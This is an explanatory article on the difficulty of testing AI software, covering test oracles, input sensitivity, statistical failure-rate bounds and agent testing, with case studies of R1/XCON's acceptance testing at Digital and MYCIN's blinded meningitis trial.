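# Why AI software resists conventional quality assurance: vague success criteria and sensitivity to small input changes

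## What software quality assurance requires and what AI software lacks

Software quality assurance is the set of methods that developers and buyers use to ensure, and demonstrate, that a program meets the buyers' needs. In most of these methods, someone writes down what the program should do, and testers run it on a selection of inputs and check each output against the written requirement. If the outputs match, the testers infer that the program will also behave properly on the far larger number of inputs they didn't try.

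Software that uses techniques from artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to test for two reasons. Many of its tasks, such as diagnosing an illness or answering a question in plain English, lack a precise definition of correct output to compare results with. Also, two inputs that a person would treat as the same can produce very different outputs, so a passed test reveals little about how the software will handle similar inputs. The computer scientist John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, described both difficulties in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), a study for NASA written with AI aids for airline pilots in mind.

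The AI software of that time consisted largely of expert systems, which are programs that perform specialised tasks that normally require a human expert, often by applying if-then rules. Models that learn from examples have since largely replaced rules, followed more recently by language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that operate other software over many steps. The two difficulties have persisted through these changes.

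### Checking an ordinary program

One of Rushby's examples of conventional code is a program that converts temperatures between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Its one-line requirement is to convert a Fahrenheit reading F to (F − 32) × 5/9 and a Celsius reading C to C × 9/5 + 32. A flag selects between the code's two branches, one for each direction.

Verification means checking that each level of description implements everything in the level above it and nothing else. A designer turns the one-line requirement into a design, which might add that results carry one decimal place, and a programmer turns the design into code. The verifier then checks the design against the requirement and the code against the design, mostly by hand. Validation consists mainly of running the finished program to show that it meets the user's original requirements. The tester enters 212 and looks for 100, then enters 32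 and looks for 0. Rushby describes the two as complementary, since each finds errors that the other misses, and notes that buyers of mission-critical systems often want an independent group to do both.

A failure occurs when a program's external behaviour departs from the user's requirements. A fault is a defect in the code that can cause a failure, though it may go years without causing one. Suppose the converter's input routine drops minus signs. This fault would cause no failures in a bakery, where staff convert oven temperatures, but it would cause them all day at a weather station in January. Reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time under stated circumstances. It therefore depends on the program's operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. Rushby gives the example of a text editor whose reliability over eight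 hours is 0.97 when used by a secretary and 0.83 when used by a hacker.

The profile also affects which tests are worth running. Rushby cites data that Currit, Dyer and Mills collected from major IBM systems. A third of the bugs had a mean time to failure of more than 5,000 years, while 2% of the bugs accounted for 1,000 times more failures than the 60% that users met least often. Random tests drawn in the proportions of real use therefore tend to find the few faults that matter to users, whereas tests that aim to cover all the code spend much of their effort on the rest. The often-quoted conclusion that random testing is thirty times as effective as coverage testing at improving reliability comes from a simple ratio of those percentages, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the number.

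### Who decides whether an output is right

Every test needs something that decides whether the output is correct, which software engineers call the test oracle. For the converter, a pocket calculator or a printed table will do. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (Felderer and Ramler, 2021) describes the oracle as the source of information about what a correct output is, and in a hand-made test that source is usually the human tester, who writes down the expected result beside the input.

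Sometimes no such source exists. This problem predates AI and affects other software too. Its classic statement is Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs. An engineer writes a program to simulate the airflow over a new wing because nobody knows the airflow, so there is no known answer to check the program's output against. Rushby reports that Weyuker proposed two ways around this. Testers can run simplified cases whose answers they can work out, or they can write a second version of the program, simpler and probably slower, and compare the two versions' results.

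Both checks help but have limits. A wing simulator may give correct results for a flat plate and still be wrong about a real wing. A second version is useful only so far as its errors are independent of those in the first, and experiments with separately written versions of the same program found that errors do tend to coincide to some extent. The problem would be worse for a medical expert system, because a second program built from interviews with the same physicians would contain their mistakes too.

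AI software adds to Weyuker's problem because some of its tasks may have no single correct result, and competent judges differ about what counts as a good one. The airflow over the wing, by contrast, has a true value even if no one can compute it. For these AI tasks, people have to agree on an oracle, because a better instrument or a longer calculation will not supply one.

### A kind of problem and a kind of technique

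Rushby began with two meanings of "AI" that the software engineer David Parnas had distinguished. The first refers to problems that formerly only human intelligence could solve. The second refers to a programming technique that uses explicitly stored knowledge and heuristics, which are rules of thumb or search shortcuts that often work but are not guaranteed to. Most AI software fits both meanings, and Rushby argued that each makes quality assurance harder in its own way.

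The criteria for success are vague because AI software is applied to ill-defined tasks. These tasks often lack a clear statement of requirements, and without one nobody can say with confidence that the program has failed. Testers then have no higher-level document to verify the program against and no expected output to use in validation. Errors can also go unnoticed when the program is in use. Rushby observed that almost any output of a diagnostic program may look reasonable when it appears, and that the error may come to light only when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine.

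Researchers disagreed about how much of this vagueness was unavoidable. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, held that working from a detailed specification had proven of little use in AI, a field that by definition tackles ill-structured problems. Rushby agreed only in part. Much of any AI system is ordinary software, and its input formats, processing rate and explanation facilities can have requirements as strict as those of a payroll program. Even for the expert part, he thought developers could sometimes state precisely how badly the system may perform, which he called a minimum competency requirement. He attributed the habit of building without requirements documents to the field's culture and history, so on his account some specifications were missing because nobody had tried to write them.

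Instability comes from the kind of technique used. It means that a small change in input that should not matter causes a large change in output. Storing knowledge explicitly does not cause instability by itself. For example, one can build the temperature converter as a knowledge-based system, a program that keeps its knowledge separate from the component that reasons with it. The knowledge is the single equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9, and a general-purpose solver finds whichever of the two temperatures is missing. This version is exactly as stable as the conventional one.

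Harm becomes possible when several pieces of knowledge apply at once and the program has to choose among them. Suppose an adviser for pilots contains two rules. One advises shutting the engine down when oil pressure is low and vibration is high. The other advises distrusting the gauge and keeping the engine running when oil pressure is low and the gauge is newly fitted. On a flight where all three facts hold, both rules match. The procedure for choosing among matching rules is called conflict resolution, and one common procedure selects the rule that uses the most recently entered fact. A pilot who enters the vibration reading last will be advised to shut the engine down, while one who enters the same three facts with the gauge last will be advised to keep it running. According to Rushby, extraneous matter elsewhere in the knowledge base can also change the choice, as can the numerical measures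 of uncertainty that some expert systems attach to facts and rules.

Sensitivity to small input changes weakens testing because testers cannot try every input. Instead, they divide the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and test one member of each. A correct answer at 68 °F is good evidence about 69 °F, because the same line of arithmetic handles both. Testers cannot identify such classes for the engine adviser by looking at the inputs, since even changing the order in which they are typed may make the program follow a different chain of rules. A passed test is then evidence of little beyond the case tested, which is why Rushby called extrapolation from test cases very risky.

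The two difficulties also make each other worse. Unstable software needs many tests, and vague success criteria make each test more work because a human expert has to judge the result. Developers responded by running few tests. Rushby mentions 10 formal test cases for MYCIN, a medical adviser, and 50 for R1, a program that configured computer orders. He infers that trials of this size served to show that a system could perform like an expert, but they could not show how often it would perform badly.

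The practice then continued out of habit. In one of the few papers of the period on quality assurance for expert systems, Green and Keyes described a vicious circle, which Rushby quotes: nobody requires verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knows how to do it, nobody knows how because nobody has done it, and nobody has done it because nobody requires it. A customer could in principle break the circle by demanding evidence before the methods were mature. Rushby in effect makes this demand, arguing that the features that make these systems hard to check also make them untrustworthy, so they need more checking than conventional programs do.

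### What a run of passed tests proves

Statistics offers a way to learn from tests without any assumption that similar inputs get similar treatment. Let p be the fraction of real-world inputs on which a program fails, and let testers draw n inputs at random from that same stream. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. A program with a high failure rate would seldom produce a clean record, so a clean record counts against high failure rates. By the usual convention one rules out every value of p under which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so

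p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives this 95% upper bound on the failure rate for several numbers of tests. The last column shows what happens if the oracle overlooks half of the wrong outputs.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound, reliable oracle | Upper bound, oracle misses half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
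| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A program that passes ten out of ten tests could still fail on one case in four, and one that passes fifty out of fifty could still fail on one in seventeen. Running 3,000 tests takes an afternoon when each run takes a fraction of a second and the output can be checked with a pocket calculator, but it is infeasible when a panel of specialists must read every output.

Even these modest figures hold only if the test cases are drawn at random from real use and the oracle is reliable. Three thousand oven temperatures will all pass in a converter that drops minus signs, so the resulting bound of 0.1% is valid for the bakery but not for the weather station. Cases that the developers picked, or easy ones that happened to be at hand, support no bound. If the oracle recognises only a fraction d of the wrong outputs, the testers are measuring p × d and must divide the bound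 by d to bound the true failure rate. The last column of the table does this for d = 0.5. In practice nobody knows d for a panel of experts, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Rushby reached much the same conditions by studying software reliability. Predictions from failure counts go wrong, he wrote, when it is unclear what counts as a failure, when the operational profile shifts between testing and use, or when the software keeps changing. He added that all three are typical of AI development. The third is easy to overlook. If a team tests on ten cases, fixes what went wrong and tests on ten more, only the last ten results apply to the latest version.

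The bound also counts all failures equally, whether a result is off in the last decimal place or crashes an aircraft. Rushby (1988) argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a companion paper for a workshop that August, that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" He remarked that even for conventional software, engineers were still debating whether the best techniques for showing that a program works well are also the best for showing that it cannot go badly wrong.

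### Two things that go by the name of brittleness

Writers on AI often call its programs brittle, a word that covers two defects that need different tests. The first is instability, as in the engine adviser, where an irrelevant change to a legitimate input changes the answer. The second is out-of-scope failure, where the program gives a confident wrong answer to a kind of input it was never built to handle. When Lenat and colleagues complained of brittleness, they meant how a program behaves on problems its builders did not foresee, which is much closer to out-of-scope failure.

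In an illustration associated with Doug Lenat, someone describes a rusty car to a program that diagnoses skin diseases. The program prompts for the colour and extent of the spots, the answers match one of its rules, and it outputs the name of a disease. Nothing in the program represents the fact that cars have no skin. The example is not a trial result, but it fits what Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems*. They wrote that the systems of their day, including MYCIN, each concentrated on a single task, and that the systems' explicit knowledge often did not include the limits of that knowledge.

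The rusty-car program might be stable, giving a slightly rustier car the same diagnosis, but the engine adviser gives contradictory answers on a case clearly within its purpose. Testers look for instability by taking a legitimate case, changing something that shouldn't matter, and checking the output. To find out-of-scope failures, they have to think of inputs that don't belong, and there are unlimited possibilities. A random sample from the operational profile will expose either defect only as often as real users encounter it.

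The remedies differ as well. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) proposed that a program facing unexpected situations needs to be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. A skin-disease program that knew something about cars might well reject the question. Adding knowledge might not help the engine adviser, and could even make it worse, because more rules might then match at the same moment.

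Ordinary programs also fail on out-of-scope inputs. Given −500 °F, the converter will return about −296 °C, although no temperature lies below −273.15 °C. A designer can add the permitted range to the requirement, and a programmer can reject everything outside it with one line of code. Such failures are harder to fix in AI software because no comparable line of code tests whether a list of symptoms describes a patient.

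### The objection that all software is discontinuous

Engineers who work on conventional software can reply that instability is not unique to AI, since all digital programs are discontinuous. A bridge that bears ten tonnes will also bear nine, but a program that handles the input 10 may crash on 9, and a single wrong character can make a correct program useless. David Parnas and colleagues raised this point in a 1990 discussion of safety-critical software, and Dick Hamlet later examined continuity as a property of programs in general. Conventional software has quality assurance despite being discontinuous, so discontinuity alone is not enough to defeat it.

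A large change in output after a small change in input is a defect only if the input change should not have mattered. With the converter's flag set to Fahrenheit, an input of 68 gives 20. Changing the flag to Celsius, the smallest change the interface permits, makes the output 154.4. Users want some jumps like this, including from AI software. Rushby recommended sensitivity analysis, in which testers slightly alter the inputs of a test case and record how far the output moves, but he warned that the method is biased toward continuity. Two patients with superficially similar symptoms may need very different diagnoses, though he would expect some further evidence to support the difference.

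With ordinary code, testers can tell where the jumps are. The converter's requirement mentions two directions, so the tester knows that the flag matters and that 68 and 69 belong together. The tester can confirm this in the code, which has one branch for each direction. Testers use the specification to divide inputs into classes, then try values well inside, just inside and just outside each class. They use the code's structure to design tests that execute every statement and take every branch. The program doesn't have to be continuous across the whole range of inputs, as long as it behaves uniformly within each class and the testers can tell where the classes end.

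This reply also has a weakness, because one input can fail while another that follows the same path through the code succeeds, and a program with a loop has infinitely many paths. Goodenough and Gerhart, whose theory of testing Rushby reviews, showed that passed tests prove a program correct if the rule for selecting them has two properties: every set of tests that satisfies the rule gives the same verdict, and for a faulty program at least one such set exposes a fault. Finding a rule with both properties is equivalent to proving the program correct. Testers of ordinary software therefore also rely on assumptions about which inputs belong together, but they can inspect the grounds for those assumptions.

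Testers have weaker grounds for confidence in a rule-based system. It has no explicit flow of control, so it has no clear paths to test. Testers can require that every rule fire at least once, and that the tests also include cases where each rule does not fire. Rushby considered anything further, such as measures for combinations of rules, a matter for research. The grounds are weaker still for a model that learns from examples. Felderer and Ramler point out that in conventional development, the rules exist before the program does, and testing checks whether the program follows them. A learning algorithm searches the data for rules that connect inputs to outputs, and at the start it is usually unclear whether it will find adequate ones. Researchers have proposed measuring coverage of a network's neurons, by analogy with the statements of a program. But testers cannot trace an individual neuron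 to a written requirement, as they could a statement that a programmer wrote for a purpose. Felderer and Ramler still consider choosing representative inputs an open challenge.

They also describe a form of instability that expert systems did not have. In adversarial examples, a little noise in an image or a recording, barely noticeable to a person if at all, causes a severe misclassification. No specification requires this sudden change in output, and no visible branch explains it. The objection that all software has discontinuities is correct, but a narrower criticism of AI software still holds, which is that its testers do not know where the discontinuities are.

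### What developers of agents report in 2026

Current accounts of testing describe the same gaps in new terms. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists the oracle problem first among its challenges. One query may produce several equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable can depend on whether the user is a product manager or a technical lead. A test that requires one exact output will reject good responses, but a looser test may miss real failures.

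Agents also vary from run to run. The engine adviser changed its advice when the pilot typed the facts in another order, but an agent may give different answers even when the input is identical. An agent that mishandles a particular request in one run out of ten will pass a single test of that request nine times out of ten. Testers would need to run the test 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating one request doesn't test how the agent handles others, so testers also need many distinct cases.

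Developers have no common standard for how many tests are enough, according to Huo and colleagues, who draw on an empirical study of open-source agent projects by Pan and others. Each project's developers decide for themselves, choosing edge cases from their knowledge of the field, grouping past queries into clusters, sampling recorded runs, or settling on a failure rate they can accept. Only about 7–8% of the tests in the projects examined addressed security, performance, resilience or similar qualities. Monitoring tools already record an agent's intermediate steps, and developers look at those records when something breaks, but they seldom turn what they find into automatic tests. Commercial teams may well test more than open-source ones. Huo and colleagues are also arguing for a research programme, which gives them a reason to stress what is missing, though their description is specific.

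The article advises organisations to base their acceptance criteria on the distribution of outcomes over many runs. By the earlier arithmetic, a criterion of at most one failure in a hundred requires about 300 clean runs on requests drawn from real use, and a reliable way to tell whether a run is clean.

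## R1 and the VAX orders: acceptance testing without an agreed right answer

In October and November 1979, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation tested whether an expert system called R1 could replace the people who planned the assembly of each customer's computer. R1 passed, but a year later staff were still correcting a large share of its work. The case is well documented because John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who created R1, wrote about it soon after the test and again the following year.

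### From a customer's order to a buildable computer

Digital let customers choose the parts of a VAX-11/780 computer individually, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order contained everything the machine needed and decide where each part should go. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) counted about 420 available parts, each with about eight relevant properties, such as voltage or number of ports. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for the job. The R1 program read an order, added missing parts, replaced incompatible ones and produced the diagrams that technicians followed when they built the machine.

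R1 had 772 if-then rules, of which 480 dealt with configuration and the rest did general work such as counting parts and printing the output. On each cycle, an interpreter found the rules whose conditions held and applied one of them. If a general rule and a special case of it both applied, the interpreter chose the special case. On 20 sample orders, averaging 88 parts each, R1 needed about 1,050 cycles per order.

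One small step shows how this worked. Suppose R1 has just placed a unibus adaptor, a board that connects peripheral devices to the processor, in a cabinet. The adaptor needs a power supply, and the order doesn't include one. Four of McDermott's rules, simplified here, cover the situation:

- If a board needs a power supply and none is available, add one to the order.
- If a power supply is available, mount it in the cabinet.
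- If the board is a unibus adaptor and a power supply is available but an H7101 regulator is not, add the regulator to the order.
- If the board is a unibus adaptor and both a power supply and the regulator are available, mount both.

On the first cycle, R1 adds a power supply. On the second, both the general rule for mounting a supply and the special rule about the regulator apply. The special rule takes precedence, so R1 adds the regulator. On the third cycle, it mounts both parts.

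If McDermott had not known about the regulator, the general rule would have mounted the power supply alone. The diagram would have looked complete, and R1 would have moved on to the next board. For most of the task, R1 built a single configuration step by step and never went back to test it, so a gap in its knowledge could produce a plausible wrong answer with no error message.

Some requirements were exact. Each board had to fit its slot, and the boards in one section of a cabinet could not draw more than a fixed amount of power. The sequence of boards along the unibus was more a matter of degree. McDermott classed sequences as optimal, almost optimal or suboptimal, and R1 used a worse class when a better one would not fit in the available space. If even a suboptimal sequence did not fit, R1 added another box to the order. Competent people could disagree about when a better sequence was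 worth the extra hardware.

### The acceptance test and the year after it

According to Rushby, who relied on an account by Gaschnig and colleagues, the plan was for 12 experts to examine R1's configurations for 50 orders. Developers would correct the deficiencies and repeat the process with 50 new orders every three weeks until R1 reached an acceptable accuracy. In practice, Digital ran five rounds, each using the ten most recent orders.

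McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), also reported 50 orders in groups of ten, but he put the number of experts at six. Both numbers could be right if only half the planned panel took part. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes. McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the parts database, and R1 reprocessed the failed orders with the next ten.

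The experts were impressed and concluded that Digital should start using R1 regularly. They also thought it would probably do better than human configurers, whose attention sometimes lapses, although McDermott did not report how many errors humans made. Digital's earlier target had been to get 75% of orders right. If each of the 12 mistakes was in a different order, R1 configured 38 of the 50 orders correctly on the first attempt, or 76%. Yet after the test, people at Digital expected it to get at least 90% right before long.

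Rushby wrote that a year later a human expert was reviewing R1's configurations and modifying 40% to 50% of them. McDermott reported that between May and December 1980, the people supervising R1 in Digital's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes: errors in the parts database, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the data typed into R1, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. R1 did not cause the last two. If each report concerned a single problem, R1's rules or database were at fault on roughly 24% of orders, more than twice what people at Digital had expected.

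An earlier figure was much better. McDermott's report of April 1980 stated that experts had examined R1's output on more than 300 orders since the test and found only nine configurations unacceptable, or about 3%. Several things changed around the time of that report:

- Digital introduced a standard form for reporting problems.
- R1 came into use at all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States.
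- The average order became considerably more complex.
- McDermott's group rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language, which reduced it from about 750 rules to 500.

The meaning of failure, the operational profile and the software may therefore all have changed within a few months. Rushby warned that reliability predictions go wrong under these conditions. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

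### Why passing predicted so little

Rushby called the choice of test orders naive because many were trivial and nobody looked for difficult ones on which R1 might fail. This criticism needs some qualification. The orders were recent and consecutive, so they came close to a sample of real use, and deliberately difficult ones would have shown little about how often R1 failed in practice.

The small number of orders weakened the test more. In McDermott's 20 sample runs, about a third of the rules fired on every order and another third never fired. He suspected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused, so the 50 test orders probably left some untested. Having only 50 orders also gave the experts few chances to notice missing rules. While building R1, McDermott had pressed them for exceptions, and they had usually assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge. Once they saw R1's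 output, they kept finding conditions they had forgotten to mention. Between April and September 1979, the number of rules rose from about 250 to 750, mostly to deal with special situations. McDermott later admitted that by the end of the test R1 had processed "only a tiny fraction of the set of possible orders".

The experts also disagreed with one another about the right way to configure the machines. Digital had no agreed gold standard, the answer against which testers score a system's output. Rushby advised settling on one before construction begins and keeping to it throughout. This would have been difficult for R1, because it worked in more detail than the people it was meant to replace. Ten of the 12 mistakes concerned details finer than those human configurers normally worked out, so the experts may have had no established practice for settling these points.

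This disagreement also makes the later figures harder to interpret. If two experts would lay out the same machine differently, some of the configurations that the reviewer modified may already have been acceptable. The procedure for problem reports was clearer, since one engineer decided whether R1 had made an error. He attributed about a fifth of the problems to confusion among the people reporting them, but a different engineer might have classified some problems differently.

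Digital also used the same test for development and for acceptance. A development test is meant to find faults so that they can be fixed, so uncovering 12 is a good result, but in an acceptance test every fault counts against the version being judged. When R1 passed an order it had previously failed, this showed that the correction worked for that order but was weak evidence about new ones. At most, the last ten orders were fresh evidence about the final version, and even if R1 had made no mistakes on them, its true failure rate could still have been one in four. McDermott gave the total number of mistakes but not the number in each round, so it is unclear whether R1 was improving on orders it had not seen before.

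Finally, Digital waited too long to consult the people who assembled the computers. According to Rushby, a year after the test nobody knew whether the technicians were using R1's detailed layouts. When someone asked them, they gave "extremely important feedback, albeit a bit overdue" about what mattered in a configuration.

McDermott described his surprise when, in July 1980, a plant manager complained that R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders. Adding them was one of the main reasons for building R1. But about 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could, then asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams were useless for this because they included parts that were not on the order.

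The experts could have checked every one of these diagrams and found it correct by the original requirement. The requirement was at fault, and only the plant's staff could notice this. After they did, R1 produced a second configuration for each incomplete order, leaving out any part whose prerequisites were missing. The change took less than one person-month.

### Separating development from acceptance

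Gaschnig and colleagues proposed nine stages for developing an expert system, each to be finished before the next begins. The table lists them as Rushby reported them, next to the closest events in McDermott's history of R1.

| Stage | Purpose | Closest event in R1's history |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level design | Define long-range goals | First meeting with Digital, December 1978 |
| Prototype | Show that the idea is feasible | Demonstration with about 250 rules, April 1979 |
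| Refinement | Run informal tests with the expert, then revise repeatedly using comments from friendly users | Experts commented on output, May to September 1979 |
| Evaluation of performance | Test competence in a structured way | The 50 orders, October to November 1979, with corrections between rounds |
| Evaluation of acceptability | Test in a structured way whether the system suits its intended setting | No such test; the plant manager complained in July 1980 |
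| Prototype service | Use the system experimentally for an extended period | Regular use under a human supervisor from January 1980 |
| Follow-up | Evaluate performance and impact in use | Problem reports from May 1980 |
| Revision | Correct the deficiencies found | Corrections throughout 1980 |
| Release | Put the system on the market and commit to maintaining it | Digital took over further development in January 1981 |

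The order of the stages helps developers work out why users reject a system. If a system has performed well in a structured test, a later rejection probably comes from the way it fits into people's work. Digital discovered mistakes in R1 and problems with how it fit into the plant's work in the same months of 1980, so a supervisor's correction could mean that R1 had made a mistake or that it had correctly done something the plant didn't want.

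The scheme would have raised the assemblers' needs before regular use began, but its stages do not specify how many cases to test or what counts as a pass. Revision also comes after the performance evaluation, with no further evaluation before release, so a team could follow all nine stages and still release a version that had never been through a structured test. This was a serious gap for R1, because McDermott believed that experts could supply much of the missing knowledge only when they saw the program make mistakes. Revision would therefore have to continue as long as R1 was given new kinds of order.

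### XCON in service

R1 grew from about 500 rules in June 1980 to 850 in December. By McDermott's rough count, only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown was missing. The other 250 added functions, including the second configuration for incomplete orders, special instructions from individual customers and floor plans for the customer's computer room. Digital was therefore expanding R1's task while still learning how well it did the original one.

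R1 later became known as XCON. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found that it was getting harder to change. Digital had developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier and was writing XCON's successor in it. With so many rules changing, even a thorough acceptance test of XCON would soon have been out of date.

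Evidence for XCON's eventual accuracy is thinner than its reputation suggests. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* states that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and that people reckoned it was saving Digital $25 million a year. It does not explain who judged the configurations or how anyone calculated the savings. Because experts had earlier disagreed, the accuracy figure means little unless we know who judged the configurations. Even if the figure is right, between 1,600 and 4,000 configurations were incorrect.

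The weak acceptance test arguably did little harm, since R1 became useful anyway. Conventional programs had failed at the task, whereas R1 was ready for supervised use after less than a person-year of work. Supervised use also tested the program with little extra work. The panel needed about 58 hours to examine 50 orders, while supervisors in the plants checked R1's output as part of their ordinary work. McDermott described the resulting problem reports as a way of continuously testing the program.

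But this reply depends on people supervising the program. In the first plant to use R1, the person who had previously configured the machines checked its diagrams before technicians received them, and could catch many errors on paper. Digital could safely learn from R1's mistakes in service because someone was looking for them. The same approach would be dangerous in a cockpit, where a pilot may have to act on a program's advice before anyone can check it. R1's success therefore supports a supervised trial of a fallible program, but not Digital's original conclusion that 50 orders had shown R1 to be ready to replace human experts.

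McDermott expected R1 to keep making mistakes, as human experts do, and he worried that its supporters at Digital had not accepted this. Whether its mistakes were tolerable depended partly on how many the human configurers made. Digital could have compared them by giving R1 and the human configurers the same orders and asking experts to judge the results without knowing which were R1's.

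## MYCIN's blinded trial: experts as the yardstick

R1's reviewers disagreed about how to lay out a computer, and Digital had never decided whose opinion was final. The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford University expert system that advised physicians on antibiotics for severe infections, designed a trial to cope with similar disagreement among specialists. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions for ten patients, mixed with prescriptions from nine human sources. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription or that one prescriber was a computer program. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, and no human source scored above 62.5%.

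### Treating an infection before anyone has identified it

MYCIN originally covered infections of the blood, and its developers later extended it to meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Bacterial meningitis can kill quickly, so a physician often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN inferred which organisms were likely from the patient's age, history and test results, using numbers called certainty factors to combine the evidence. It then looked for drugs that would work against the most likely organisms and that the patient could tolerate.

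Rushby described two possible gold standards for such a program: the true answer, or the answer experts give from the same information. In meningitis, the true answer often becomes known later, when the laboratory identifies the organism. A tester can then check whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against it. But if this is the only check, physicians can score well by prescribing many drugs, including unnecessary ones. The physicians who had treated the ten patients never missed a treatable organism, but their strategy was to give several broad-spectrum drugs. They prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs expose the patient to toxic effects and further infections.

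Whether a prescription is good therefore depends on what the physician could have known at the time, and on how the danger of leaving out a drug compares with the harm of adding one. A laboratory result cannot show whether the physician chose well. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, describe the same obstacle in tax planning. A tester can subtract a model's numerical output from the observed value, but comparing two pages of tax advice takes considerable expertise, and even then the difference may be hard to measure.

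Some diagnostic programs don't have this problem. For a program that finds faults in electrical circuits, Rushby suggested injecting faults into a mathematical model of the circuit, feeding the resulting symptoms to the program and checking whether it identifies the right fault. Testers can automate the whole procedure. Nobody had a comparable model of a patient with meningitis, so MYCIN's developers turned to experts.

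They had already tried this with blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the specialists knew what they were evaluating and disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. Experts' time was also limited. According to Rushby, the specialists in one early evaluation of MYCIN took a year to return all their booklets.

### Ten patients and ten prescribers

For the meningitis trial, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its knowledge of meningitis chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with at most three viral cases. A written summary of each case gave the patient's history, examination and laboratory results up to the start of treatment. The team ran MYCIN on these summaries without modifying the program.

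Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same summaries. They could consult any books and take as long as they wanted. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a ninth human entry.

The eight evaluators worked at other institutions and had all published on the management of meningitis. For each case, they first wrote their own recommendation, then rated the ten prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format, as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight evaluators, each prescriber received 80 ratings. The table counts the first two categories as acceptable.

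| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to at least five evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
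| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Blinding matters because an evaluator who knows that a computer wrote a prescription may judge computers in general rather than the prescription. Asking evaluators to commit to a recommendation before reading the prescriptions made it harder for them to drift toward the first one they read. Including a student also tested the evaluators. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, the ratings would have had little to do with skill. The student came last by a wide margin, which gives some reason to trust the panel.

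People still rank differently under the two gold standards. Faculty 5 covered every treatable organism but received fewer acceptable ratings than the resident, who missed one. Faculty 1 also missed one but received the most acceptable ratings of any human. A team's verdict on the same prescriptions could therefore have depended on which standard it chose.

### What ten difficult cases could not show

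MYCIN's lead over the best human was two ratings out of 80, so one evaluator changing his mind about two prescriptions would have erased it. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but that test only rejects the hypothesis that all ten were equally good, and the student's low score explains much of the result. The trial supports their more modest claim that MYCIN compared favourably with Stanford's specialists, but it does not establish that MYCIN was better.

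The 80 ratings also make the trial look larger than it was, because they came from eight evaluators judging the same ten cases. Having eight opinions on one prescription helps in judging that prescription but gives little evidence of how MYCIN would do with the next patient. MYCIN satisfied a majority of the panel in seven of the ten cases. If the cases had been a random sample, the usual 95% interval for its long-run success rate would run from about 35% to 93%.

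Yu and colleagues chose hard and varied cases rather than a random sample. They argued that consecutive patients might have had a narrow range of infections, which would not have fully tested either MYCIN or the physicians. Digital had made the opposite choice when selecting test orders for R1.

Five of the seven failures in the column for uncovered organisms came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Each prescriber treated each case once, so these failures came from five different prescribers, and no one else left an organism uncovered. Without that patient, only the student would have had any failures in this column.

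The rating scale also didn't show how serious a mistake was. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In two of them most evaluators wanted a pair of drugs, and in the third the panel split evenly. One human prescriber gave no antimicrobial to a patient with meningococcal meningitis. The lowest mark for either kind of error was "not acceptable", although omitting a second drug and giving no treatment carry very different risks. A count of acceptable prescriptions therefore doesn't show how badly a system can fail, which is Rushby's question.

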